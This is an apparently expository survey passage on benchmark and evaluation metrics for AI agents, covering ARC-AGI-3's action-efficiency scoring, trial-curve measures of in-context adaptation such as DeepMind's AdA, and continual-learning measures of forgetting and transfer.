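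Limits on computing power can still affect the score indirectly. Banwait's agent competed on the hidden games with a freely available model, one graphics processor, no internet access and nine hours for the whole set. It scored 16.53 per cent, compared with 1.21 per cent for the winner of the competition's first milestone. The gap between its score and those of commercial models reflects both their greater ability and the resources available to them.

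Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize puts the human cost at $12.78 per attempted game, before bonuses. It plots cost beside performance on its leaderboard, but cost doesn't affect RHAE. Cost and performance don't always rise together. In the Provider Adapter, Astra's runs got steadily cheaper as reasoning effort increased, from $23,457 with none to $17,332 at the maximum.

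Chollet's formula would count relevant prior knowledge against a learner, but RHAE starts counting at the first action, so it ignores what a model learned in training. As with ARC's earlier puzzles, keeping the games hidden doesn't stop a developer from training a model on similar ones. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public, and that training on similar puzzles could explain part of its gain. Nobody has shown that this happened. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a puzzle with common rules but scored below the older model when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar puzzles, but a single private test can't identify the cause.

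ARC Prize tries to limit the problem by reporting official scores only for general-purpose systems not specially prepared for the test. It can check a harness for such preparation far more easily than it can check a company's training data.

### The case against the square

Critics of the squared penalty argue that it makes a wide range of imperfect play look like failure. An agent that finishes every level in three times the baseline number of actions has worked out the rules and goals of every game, yet it scores 11 per cent. The extra weight on later levels adds to this effect, making the score a poor measure of progress until an agent is close to human efficiency. Squaring also magnifies errors in the baseline. If a lucky group of players sets it at 8 when 10 would be typical, an agent that takes 10 actions scores 64 per cent instead of 100.

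When an agent uses fewer actions than people, the cap hides most of its advantage. An agent reaches the maximum level score with about 7 per cent fewer actions than the baseline. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level than the baseline on average and scored 98.6 per cent. An agent that used twice as many actions as Astra could have scored about the same.

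The early models scored very low at launch because they finished very few levels, not because of the squaring. ARC Prize stops agents at five times the baseline, so squaring can cut a completed level's score by at most a factor of five. Without squaring, Opus 4.6's score of 0.50 per cent would have been at most 2.5 per cent.

Neither people nor models had a direct incentive to save actions. ARC Prize paid its testers for finishing games, and OpenAI notes that models aren't told how they will be scored. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game's rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although it had expected machines to need far more exploration than people even in games they solved. If this finding holds, the share of levels completed would rank these models in much the same order as a score that also counts actions, and the action count would mainly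 identify agents that rely on trial and error.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said at launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system had achieved AGI, and repeated this after Astra scored 99.9 per cent, although OpenAI had presented the model as the start of the AGI era. ARC Prize regards the result as real progress in generalisation, but notes that its games have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, unlike most problems outside the test. It is considering how its next benchmark could measure open-ended innovation and a system's ability to improve itself.

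## How fast an agent adapts to a new task

ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions an agent needs the first time it plays a game. A tester can also give the agent several trials of the same unfamiliar task and see how its score changes. The task resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory, so it can go straight to an object it spent the first trial looking for.

Researchers call this in-context adaptation if the agent's weights, the numbers that its training adjusted, stay fixed. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the policy of such an agent as

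π_θ(a | s, C)

where θ stands for the weights, s for the current state and C for the context, a record of the earlier states, actions and rewards in the task. C is empty at the start and grows with every step. Everything the agent has learned about the task is in C, so erasing C returns the agent to where it began. Learning that changes the weights can also damage old skills, a risk that doesn't arise here.

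Agents often learn to adapt quickly through meta-reinforcement learning. During training, the agent gets several trials at each of many tasks, and its weights change to increase its total reward across the trials. Exploring in the first trial can increase reward in later ones, so the network comes to use its memory to learn.

### Six summaries of one curve

A plot of the agent's score against the number of the trial is its trial curve. Suppose two agents, P and Q, each take four trials of a task:

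| Agent | Trial 1 | Trial 2 | Trial 3 | Trial 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

If s₁ to s₄ are the scores, these are the usual ways to summarise them:

| Measure | Calculation | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial score | s₁ | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Last-trial score | s₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Gain | s₄ − s₁ | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Area under the curve, as a mean | (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) / 4 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
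| Trials to reach 0.7 | First trial with a score of at least 0.7 | 1 | 3 |
| Regret | (1 − s₁) + (1 − s₂) + (1 − s₃) + (1 − s₄) | 1.09 | 1.95 |

P and Q have the same last-trial score, but Q's gain is 13 times P's. A low first score inflates gain. If Q had scored 0 on its first trial and the same as before on the rest, its gain would rise to 0.75 although it had done worse. P could never gain more than 0.30, however fast it learned. The last-trial score favors prior competence, because an agent that scored 0.75 on all four trials would tie with P and Q without having learned anything.

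The number of trials needed to reach a threshold depends on the threshold chosen. P reaches 0.7 two trials sooner than Q, but both need four trials to reach 0.75.

Regret is how much less reward an agent earns than a reference, here a player that scores 1 on every trial. With a fixed reference, regret and the mean rank agents in the same order. But even a perfect learner can have regret. In one task from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), a DeepMind study, one of three spheres produces the object that the player needs, and the player has time to reach only one sphere per trial. The best possible learner succeeds on the first trial a third of the time, on the second two thirds of the time and on the third every time. Its expected regret is 1, even though no learner could do better.

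Researchers also measure regret against weaker references. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) compares a learner that can follow any of four advisers with the single adviser that turned out best over 100 rounds. A learner that switches advisers at the right moments can therefore have negative regret.

These measures also conflict on real results. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024) tests language models that classify text and learn from feedback on their own answers. The table shows two methods' results with a Llama model on Banking77, a set of questions from bank customers. The gain is the difference between the two accuracies.

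| Method | First accuracy | Final accuracy | Gain | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive+ | 0.152 | 0.648 | 0.496 | 4,358 |
| Stochastic | 0.172 | 0.660 | 0.488 | 4,613 |

Stochastic ends with higher accuracy, but Naive+ improves more and makes 255 fewer mistakes along the way. The differences in accuracy are small enough to be due to chance.

### DeepMind's AdA

XLand's 2021 metric scored agents on a single attempt at each task. For its Adaptive Agent, AdA, DeepMind added rules to XLand that players may have to discover. A rule might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube with a purple cube when the two come close together. Some rules destroy an object the player needs. AdA sees its goal and latest reward, but some or all of the rules may be hidden.

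AdA trained on one to six trials per task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. DeepMind then tested it on 1,000 tasks from the same generator, with games and terrain that AdA hadn't trained on. It ran separate tests with k = 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 trials and counted only the reward from the last trial of each. An agent can therefore explore in its early trials without lowering its score, as it might if the score were a mean over trials. AdA is given the number of trials but doesn't seem to use it, since its first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial or eight. DeepMind suggests that this may be the best policy for these tasks, or that the training discouraged sacrificing early reward.

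To make the tasks comparable, the researchers trained a copy of AdA further on the test tasks. They then divided AdA's reward on each task by the copy's best last-trial reward with any number of trials up to 13. A score of 1 therefore means that AdA did as well after a few trials as a copy that had already practised the test tasks. This is a sensible reference for adaptation, but a score of 1 doesn't mean perfect play. The fine-tuned copy is a weak reference on at least two of DeepMind's hand-designed tasks, because it failed them too.

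DeepMind reports the median and 20th percentile of AdA's scores. With more trials, AdA's scores improved on more than 80 per cent of the test set. Scores rose most on the second trial and kept rising up to the thirteenth. AdA's first-trial scores matched those of an agent trained only on single trials, so the gains were not due to a poor start.

The evidence for the 80 per cent figure is a chart that sorts the scores for each k from worst to best. Most percentiles rise with k. However, like XLand's 2021 percentiles, the chart doesn't track individual tasks, so the number of tasks that improved is unknown.

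Gains are also noisy. When AdA repeated a task with the same number of trials, the standard deviation of its score was as high as 0.43. Averaging 50 repetitions reduced this to at most 0.06. A gain is the difference between two such averages, so its standard deviation can still exceed 0.08, which is more than P's gain.

Versions of AdA trained with at most six trials per episode stopped improving after 13 trials. When DeepMind raised the maximum to 24 and lengthened the agent's memory to match, it kept adapting over episodes of more than 30 minutes. An agent that stops improving may therefore have reached the limits of its training, even if there is more to learn about the task.

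To choose between versions of AdA, DeepMind ranked one above another only if its median scores on the hand-designed tasks Pareto-dominated the other's across every k. P beats Q by this rule. DeepMind then used Nash averaging, with an imagined opponent choosing k, to get a single number for each agent. The researchers state that two agents tie whenever neither dominates the other, but the method doesn't guarantee this. If Q scored 0.90 on its last trial, neither agent would dominate, but the opponent would always choose k = 1 because both agents do worst with one trial. P would be rated 0.70 and Q 0.10. A rating intended to reward adaptation can therefore become the first-trial score unless the scores at each k are rescaled first.

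### What "human timescale" means

DeepMind also compared AdA with 100 people on 30 of the hand-designed tasks. The players first completed 23 training tasks to learn the controls and how XLand works. Because people remember earlier attempts, each player attempted a given task with only one value of k (1, 2, 3, 5 or 8). Every combination of task and k had at least 17 results.

Median scores rose with more trials for both AdA and the human players. On most tasks, AdA improved about as steeply as people did, or more steeply, especially over the first few trials. People solved a few tasks that AdA couldn't. In one, touching either of two objects destroys it, so the player has to push them together with a third. AdA solved a task that people couldn't, which required handling eight objects on top of a plateau without knocking them off.

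The players reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. DeepMind therefore published a second version of the chart, in which it divided AdA's scores by AdA's highest score and the players' scores by the players' highest. Both curves then peak at 1 and differ only in shape. This corrects for a handicap that lowers every score by the same proportion, but it would also hide a real difference in skill. If agent D from the running example scored 0.05 on every trial, all its scores would become 1. The correction also doesn't help if lag made it harder for people to explore, because they would then have learned less from each trial.

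The study supports the fairly narrow claim that AdA improves over about as many trials as people need on these 30 tasks. Eight trials take at most 5 minutes and 20 seconds. The phrase "human timescale" doesn't cover AdA's training, which took 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play at its rate of 7.5 steps a second. The human players had 23 practice tasks and their prior life experience. AdA never trained on the 30 tasks, but they weren't a fully independent test because DeepMind had used them to choose AdA's training settings.

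### Learning a rule or recognising a task

A rising curve may mean that an agent has worked out a new rule, or that it needed a few trials to recognize which familiar kind of task it was facing. Recognition is useful, but it won't help with a new rule.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) separates recognising a task from learning it in language models. A model that sees film reviews labelled "positive" and "negative" can recognise the task from the words alone and use what it already knows, without learning from how the reviews and labels are paired. The test for learning replaces each label with a meaningless symbol, chosen at random for each prompt, so the model can do well only by using the pairs. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during training, and that in-context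 learning was worse when the competition was stronger.

DeepMind's hand-designed tasks include a similar test. Four of them have the same terrain, the same goal and the same number of hidden rules, so a player can't tell them apart at the start. One requires bringing two objects of the same colour together, and another triggering three rules. An agent that goes by appearance will start the same way on all four, and can only work out what to do next from the results of its actions. If it had practised all of these patterns in training, though, it might still be working out which one applied.

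An agent that improves quickly on a test task may only be recognising it as similar to a training task. Testers can rule this out only by using tasks unlike those in training. *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) classifies systems by the tasks on which they improve. A system that has memorised its training tasks does well on them immediately. One that identifies tasks improves with more examples, but only on tasks very similar to those in training. A general-purpose learner also improves on significantly different tasks.

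XLand isn't publicly available, so Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) built an open version, *XLand-MiniGrid*, on a two-dimensional grid. They hid the goal and the rules from the agent, and kept each trial too short for it to try everything every time. In one experiment, they trained agents on three types of goal: holding an object, standing next to one and putting two side by side. They then tested the agents on 4,096 tasks with other types of goal, such as placing one object directly above another. The agents scored much lower than in training, even on the simplest set of tasks.

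Nikulin and colleagues report the return over 25 trials as a mean and a 20th percentile across tasks, and recommend the percentile because easy tasks dominate the mean. Neither number shows the shape of the trial curve. Over 25 trials, the return mostly measures the level an agent settles at. If P and Q both stayed at 0.75 from the fourth trial on, their totals would differ by less than 5 per cent.

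More recent studies also test agents on kinds of task that were absent from training. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trains language models on games such as Minesweeper and Blackjack and tests them on others, including Mastermind. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests agents with new partners in both familiar and new environments. Comparing the two results shows whether an agent that can adapt to a new partner still does so when the environment is also new.

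An adaptive agent's gains can be much smaller on new tasks than on familiar ones. In *VLRLA* (2026), a robot-control model that adapts from its own attempts beat the original model's success rate by 17.6 percentage points on six tasks from its training and by 7.3 points on six new ones. The adaptive model also had extra training, so its gains may not come only from adaptation during the test.

Prior knowledge, which Chollet wants testers to account for, can also make a trial curve steeper. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), an agent trained on many navigation tasks often went straight to a reward after finding it once. Standard learning programs did worse with the same data. The researchers attribute the agent's advantage to what it had already learned about that family of tasks.

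A demonstration can separate an agent's ability to find a solution from its ability to use one. DeepMind had a fine-tuned agent play the first trial while AdA watched through the same camera. AdA then did better than it did without help, but not as well as the demonstrator. On tasks that required three or more rules, it tended to remember only some of them, so memory was at least part of its difficulty there, which the usual trial curve would not have shown.

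*Vintix II* (2026) tests one model on 46 new tasks, both with expert demonstrations and from an empty context. With demonstrations, the model scored between 78 and 102 per cent of the demonstrator's level in four of the ten domains. Those results show how well the model can copy an expert, but not whether it could have found the solution by itself.

### When a higher score isn't faster learning

Some measures can rise even when an agent does not adapt. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) reports pass@k, the share of tasks solved within k attempts, for one, two and three attempts. Its agent, LaMer, solved 55.9 per cent of puzzles in the box-pushing game Sokoban within three attempts, while the strongest agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning solved 44.1 per cent. But an agent with a constant 24 per cent chance of success on each attempt would also solve about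 56 per cent within three. A pass@k result shows learning only if it is higher than independent attempts would produce at the agent's first-attempt success rate.

A cumulative total has a different weakness, which is that it depends on initial skill as well as learning speed. In *How Far Can LLMs Improve from Experience?* (2025), eight students and several language models played 20 rounds of Twenty Questions. All eight students earned more in total than the best model, a version of Claude, and the researchers conclude that people learned faster. A higher total alone doesn't establish this, because a player who was better from the first round would also finish ahead. Likewise, P has a higher total score than Q, although Q improves far more.

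Splitting regret by cause can show what a learner failed to learn. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports regret separately for noise, exceptions, gradual drift and rules, along with how long a learner waits before it considers a wider set of explanations. One policy that never revises its beliefs had a regret of 9.81 in cases that involved a rule, but −0.58 for both noise and drift, where it did better than the reference policy.

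## Transfer and forgetting over a sequence of tasks

An agent that adapts quickly to a new task may lose older skills. Continual learning, also called lifelong learning, is the study of agents that learn tasks one after another. Its metrics measure how learning one task affects performance on the others. Most were designed for agents whose weights keep changing rather than agents that adapt only through memory.

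### The score matrix

In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) record an agent's test scores in a matrix R. The agent trains on tasks 1 to T in order, and after finishing each one, it is tested on all of them. R(i, j) is its score on task j after training on task i, so row i gives its scores on all the tasks at that point.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
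| After training on task 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| After training on task 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| After training on task 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The diagonal (0.80, 0.85, 0.90) holds the scores right after training on each task. Scores below it are for tasks the agent learned earlier, and scores above it are for tasks it hasn't trained on yet. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato calculate three numbers:

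- Average accuracy is the mean of the last row: (0.50 + 0.75 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.717.
- Backward transfer is the average of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over every task except the last: ((0.50 − 0.80) + (0.75 − 0.85)) / 2 = −0.20.
- Forward transfer is the average of R(i − 1, i) − bᵢ over every task except the first, where bᵢ is the untrained score: ((0.20 − 0.10) + (0.25 − 0.10)) / 2 = 0.125.

The agent's scores on its earlier tasks fell by an average of 0.20. Before training on tasks 2 and 3, it already scored 0.125 higher on them than an untrained agent.

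This kind of forward transfer is measured zero-shot, so an agent that starts a new task badly but learns it faster because of earlier training gets no credit. The agent also needs some way to tell what the new task is. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato identified their tasks only by number and didn't expect much forward transfer. In one experiment, where the pixels of handwritten digits were scrambled differently for each task, an ordinary network's forward transfer was 0.009.

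### Forgetting and intransigence

*Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) defines forgetting as the agent's best earlier score on a task minus its current score. In the example, this is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 for task 1 and 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.10 for task 2, an average of 0.20. This average equals backward transfer with the sign reversed because the agent scored highest on each task right after training on it.

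Backward transfer and forgetting differ when later training first improves and then worsens performance on an earlier task. In an example from Chaudhry and colleagues, an agent's accuracy on task 1 is 0.7 after the first task, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 after the next three. Backward transfer is −0.2, the change from 0.7 to 0.5, but forgetting is 0.3 because it is measured from the peak of 0.8.

Their other measure, intransigence, is the inability to learn a new task:

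Iₖ = a*ₖ − R(k, k)

Here a*ₖ is the score on task k of a reference model trained on the data from tasks 1 to k together. If the reference scored 0.95 on task 3, the agent's intransigence would be 0.05. A negative value means learning the tasks in sequence worked better than learning them together.

Reducing forgetting often increases intransigence, which is difficulty learning new tasks. Restricting changes to a network to protect old skills also limits how much it can change to learn new ones.

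An agent that learns nothing and scores 0.10 everywhere in the matrix has a forgetting of 0, which is better than the 0.20 of the agent that learned all three tasks. Its average accuracy and its intransigence of 0.85 on task 3 both show the failure to learn. Agents A to D also tie at zero forgetting if they are finished programs that no longer learn, because every row of an agent's matrix is then the same.

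Lopez-Paz and Ranzato tested several methods on 20 tasks, each with handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The last column below, the mean of the diagonal, follows from the other two because it equals average accuracy minus (T − 1)/T times backward transfer.

| Method | Average accuracy | Backward transfer | Average just after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.61 |
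| A separate small network per task | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) | 0.55 | −0.19 | 0.73 |
| Gradient episodic memory (GEM) | 0.86 | +0.05 | 0.81 |

The separate networks can't forget because later training never changes them, but they didn't learn the tasks well. EWC, which discourages changes to weights that matter for earlier tasks, forgot more than the ordinary network but still finished with slightly higher accuracy because it had learned more. GEM stores examples from old tasks and adjusts any update that would increase the error on them. It had the highest accuracy and positive backward transfer.

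### Continual World

These formulas suit classification, where accuracy always lies between 0 and 1, but in reinforcement learning, returns have different scales across tasks. Zero-shot scores are often uninformative, because an agent may have no way to know the goal of a new task. Training can also take millions of steps, so the main benefit of earlier experience may be faster learning.

Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, therefore compare learning curves. They average an agent's success rate over the whole time it trains on task i, which gives the area under its curve, AUCᵢ. They do the same for a reference agent that learns only that task from scratch, which gives AUCᵢᵇ. Forward transfer is

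FTᵢ = (AUCᵢ − AUCᵢᵇ) / (1 − AUCᵢᵇ)

If the agent averages 0.6 during training and the reference averages 0.5, forward transfer is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. Like Chollet's formula, this measure gives a higher score to an agent that needs less experience to learn, because learning sooner increases the area under the training curve.

The measure can't exceed 1, but it has no fixed minimum. If the reference averages 0.9, an agent that never succeeds scores −9, which would cancel out perfect transfer on nine other tasks.

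The Continual World benchmark trains a simulated robot arm on tasks such as hammering, pushing an object and closing a window. In the main sequence, the agent goes through ten tasks twice, training for a million steps on each task each time. Wołczyk and colleagues ran most methods 20 times. They define forgetting as the drop in success on a task from just after training on it to the end of the sequence, so the column for success just after training is the sum of final success and forgetting.

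| Method | Final success | Forgetting | Success just after training | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| L2 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.45 | −0.71 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.62 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Perfect Memory | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | −1.34 |

Fine-tuning, which continues training on each new task, learned well but forgot almost everything. L2, which discourages all weights from changing, forgot almost nothing but learned much less. Perfect Memory, which keeps all past experience for training, forgot little, mostly because it learned little. PackNet, which freezes part of the network after each task, was the only one of these methods to combine high final success with positive transfer.

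To estimate how much transfer was possible, the researchers measured how much training on each task helped with each other task. An agent that benefited on each task as much as it would from the single most helpful earlier task would average 0.46 in transfer, but no method reached half of that.

Transfer even fell when the tasks were repeated, from 0.32 to 0.08 for fine-tuning and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet. One cause was the training procedure, which discarded stored experience whenever the task changed and then collected new data with random actions. In separate tests, transfer from a task to itself improved when the researchers kept the old data or used the trained policy to explore.

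### CORA and the Lifelong Learning Metrics

Powers, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *CORA*, avoid separate single-task runs because these would roughly double the computing cost. Their benchmarks include six Atari games, six Procgen games, 15 tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, and four sequences of household chores in a simulator. CORA's forward transfer is

10 × (score before training on the task − untrained score) / |highest score on the task in that run|

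CORA divides forgetting by the same quantity. On Atari, the forgetting score was 5.6 for IMPALA, a standard learning method, and 1.1 for CLEAR, which replays stored experience. IMPALA's forward transfer was 0.2 on Atari and 4.3 on NetHack, where the first five tasks are all similar rooms.

Each change in score is divided by the agent's own best score, so a small change can look large in a weak agent. An agent that rises from 0.01 to a best score of 0.05 gets a forward transfer of 8, while one that rises from 0.40 to 0.60 gets 3.3. This may have affected the household results, where all the agents had low returns. CLEAR had the highest returns overall, but its forward transfer was negative on all four sequences. Powers and colleagues warn that the transfer and forgetting scores mean less when returns are this low.

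New, Baker and colleagues (2022), in *Lifelong Learning Metrics*, wrote a common set of measures for a research programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. They measure forward transfer as a contrast between an agent's score on an unfamiliar task after training on another task, a, and its score before, b:

(a − b) / (a + b)

Unlike a ratio, this measure still works when the first score is 0. But a rise from 0.10 to 0.20 scores 0.33, the same as a rise from 0.40 to 0.80, and a rise from 0 to 0.001 scores the maximum of 1. New and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends heavily on initial performance.

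Their sample efficiency compares the agent with a single-task expert, an agent that learns only one task:

(agent's plateau / expert's plateau) × (expert's time to plateau / agent's time to plateau)

This can also favour a weak agent. Suppose the expert levels off at 1 after 1,000 episodes, and an agent like D levels off at 0.05 after ten. The agent's sample efficiency is (0.05 / 1) × (1,000 / 10) = 5, although it has learned almost nothing. It would score low on their relative performance measure, which divides the agent's total reward during training by the expert's over the same number of episodes.

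### Different measures with the same name

Papers use "forward transfer" and "backward transfer" for different quantities. *The CLEAR Benchmark* (2022), an image benchmark unrelated to the replay method of the same name, defines backward transfer as the plain average of the scores below the diagonal and forward transfer as the average of those above it. In the three-task example, these definitions give a backward transfer of 0.617 instead of −0.20 and a forward transfer of 0.183 instead of 0.125.

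*Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), a robot study, defines forward transfer on a task as the score right after training on it minus the score of a model trained on that task alone. If single-task models scored 0.90 on tasks 2 and 3, the example agent's forward transfer would be −0.025. By this definition, earlier learning made the agent slightly worse at new tasks, while the 2017 formula shows a benefit.

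The sign convention for backward transfer also varies between papers. A higher value is better in the 2017 definition, but in *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) a lower value means less forgetting. The abbreviation NBT stands for "normalized backward transfer" in *RIFAR* (2026) and "negative backward transfer" in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026). Readers can compare two papers' scores only after checking their formulas.

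### The order of the tasks

The same agent can get different scores if the tasks come in a different order. Transfer may work in only one direction, as New and colleagues note. For example, learning to hammer may help with pushing but not the other way round. The last task also can't add to the forgetting score, so an agent that tends to lose one particular skill scores better when the tester puts that skill last.

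Wołczyk and colleagues chose their task order to include both strong and weak transfer, then checked that another order and a sequence of 30 tasks led to the same conclusions. Powers and colleagues mostly kept the task orders from earlier work.

*PATH-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the order of one set of tasks could change the ranking of agents built from language models. It then introduced a test that controls the order. An agent attempts a "probe" task, works through five tasks chosen to help with it, and attempts the probe again. The agent then works through 100 more tasks, with the probe returning every 6 to 12 tasks. Of these 100 tasks, 70 per cent tend to improve performance on the probe in the helpful condition and to reduce it in the harmful condition. To classify the tasks, *PATH-Bench* tested, for pairs of tasks, whether giving three language models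 one task as a worked example raised or lowered their scores on the other.

The eight agents tested keep notes, past attempts or reusable skills while the model's weights stay fixed. Forward transfer is the average improvement on later probes over the first attempt, so it includes the effect of the five warm-up tasks. For two agents on programming tasks, the table uses the published measures to separate that effect from the effect of the other 100 tasks, in percentage points.

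| Agent and condition | Change in warm-up | Average later change | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG-v2, helpful | −0.4 | +5.0 | 4.6 |
| HippoRAG-v2, harmful | +17.2 | −10.2 | 7.0 |
| BGE-M3 RAG, helpful | +6.0 | −5.3 | 0.7 |
| BGE-M3 RAG, harmful | +20.0 | −14.9 | 5.1 |

Both agents have higher forward transfer in the harmful condition, but only because they gained so much during warm-up. The harmful tasks then removed more than half of that gain. Each condition used separately sampled sequences, which may explain why the warm-up gains differ.

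The results also depended on the type of task. AutoSkill, which stores reusable skills, had the highest average score on programming tasks in both conditions. On tasks that used software tools, it did slightly worse than the same model with no memory. Fixed weights therefore don't fully protect an agent from interference, because the agent can still retrieve misleading notes.

### Baselines and uncounted resources

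Any transfer score that uses a single-task baseline depends on how well that baseline learns. Suppose an agent's average success during training is 0.6. Its transfer on the Continual World measure is 0.2 if the single-task agent averages 0.5, but 0.43 if poor training settings reduce that average to 0.3, even though the agent itself is no better. Wołczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on these settings.

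The formula also varies. *The Effectiveness of World Models for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) divides by 1 minus the continual agent's average instead of 1 minus the baseline's. If the continual agent averages 0.6 and the baseline 0.5, this gives 0.25 instead of 0.2. An untrained baseline, as in CORA, takes less compute and is less sensitive to training settings, but it can't show whether earlier tasks made learning faster.

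None of these scores accounts for the resources an agent uses to remember. PackNet needs 50 per cent more network parameters than fine-tuning. It must also be given the number of tasks in advance and the identity of the current task during the test.

A test can be much easier if the model is told which task each example comes from. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of a network that learns handwritten digits in pairs. If the network is told that a test image comes from the last pair, it only has to choose between 8 and 9; otherwise it has to choose among all ten digits. If each task had a single label, naming the task would give away the answer.

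In the rotated-digit experiment, GEM stored up to 5,120 examples, about a quarter of the training data. On tasks with photographs of objects, increasing the memory from 200 examples to 5,120 raised GEM's average accuracy from 0.487 to 0.654. Comparing GEM with a method that stores no data therefore tests the value of the stored examples as well as the method.

A developer could keep all the data and, whenever a new task arrived, retrain the network from scratch on every task so far. This would probably prevent most forgetting, but 20 equal tasks would require 210 tasks' worth of training instead of 20. Storing the data also doesn't guarantee a good result, as Perfect Memory's low success rate in Continual World shows.

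### Language models and their agents

Further training can also make a language model worse at tasks it already does well. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) measures this forgetting as the average drop in accuracy on tasks other than the one the model is learning. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce correct answers, caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning across the tasks and models in the study.

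*Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion after training a model on seven sets of questions about images, one after another. It compares each final score with the best earlier score on the same task, as Chaudhry and colleagues do.

The advantage may come from the training data more than from reinforcement learning itself. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own answers. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes research in which supervised fine-tuning also caused less forgetting when the training answers were close to what the model would have produced.

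Studies of agents increasingly report a full or partial score matrix. *LifeMem* (2026) gives one for GPT-4o-mini with a method called Synapse, which went through nine sets of agent tasks in order. These are the results for four of them:

| Task set | Just after learning it | At the end | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 35.25 | 35.25 | 0 | 0% |
| APIBank | 45.42 | 36.64 | −8.78 | −19.3% |
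| HotpotQA | 36.00 | 31.00 | −5.00 | −13.9% |
| MiniWoB++ | 77.08 | 75.00 | −2.08 | −2.7% |

Over the eight sets that were followed by later tasks, the average change in score was −3.1 points by the 2017 formula. *LifeMem* uses relative changes, which average −7.0 per cent and give more weight to losses on tasks with low scores. ScienceWorld has a backward transfer of 0, but its score rose to 38.13 before falling back, so the agent forgot at least 2.88 points by Chaudhry and colleagues' definition.

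For coding agents, *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) proposes combining accuracy, forgetting, transfer and learning speed into one score with adjustable weights. The score includes a penalty for forgetting and a reward for backward transfer, so the same loss can count twice. In the three-task example, the score would penalise the agent for forgetting of 0.20 and again for backward transfer of −0.20.

*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) uses a simpler comparison for its coding tasks. An agent fixes 19 real software faults in a fixed order, once keeping its memory from one fault to the next and once starting each fault without it. Both runs use the same faults, so differences in difficulty between early and late ones don't distort the comparison. Memory is expected mainly to improve efficiency, since an agent that remembers where the important code is and which tests are reliable should need fewer commands.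 By default, the agent fixes nine faults from one project and then ten from another. It never returns to the first project, so this order can measure whether its notes help with related work but not whether it still remembers the first project after working on the second.
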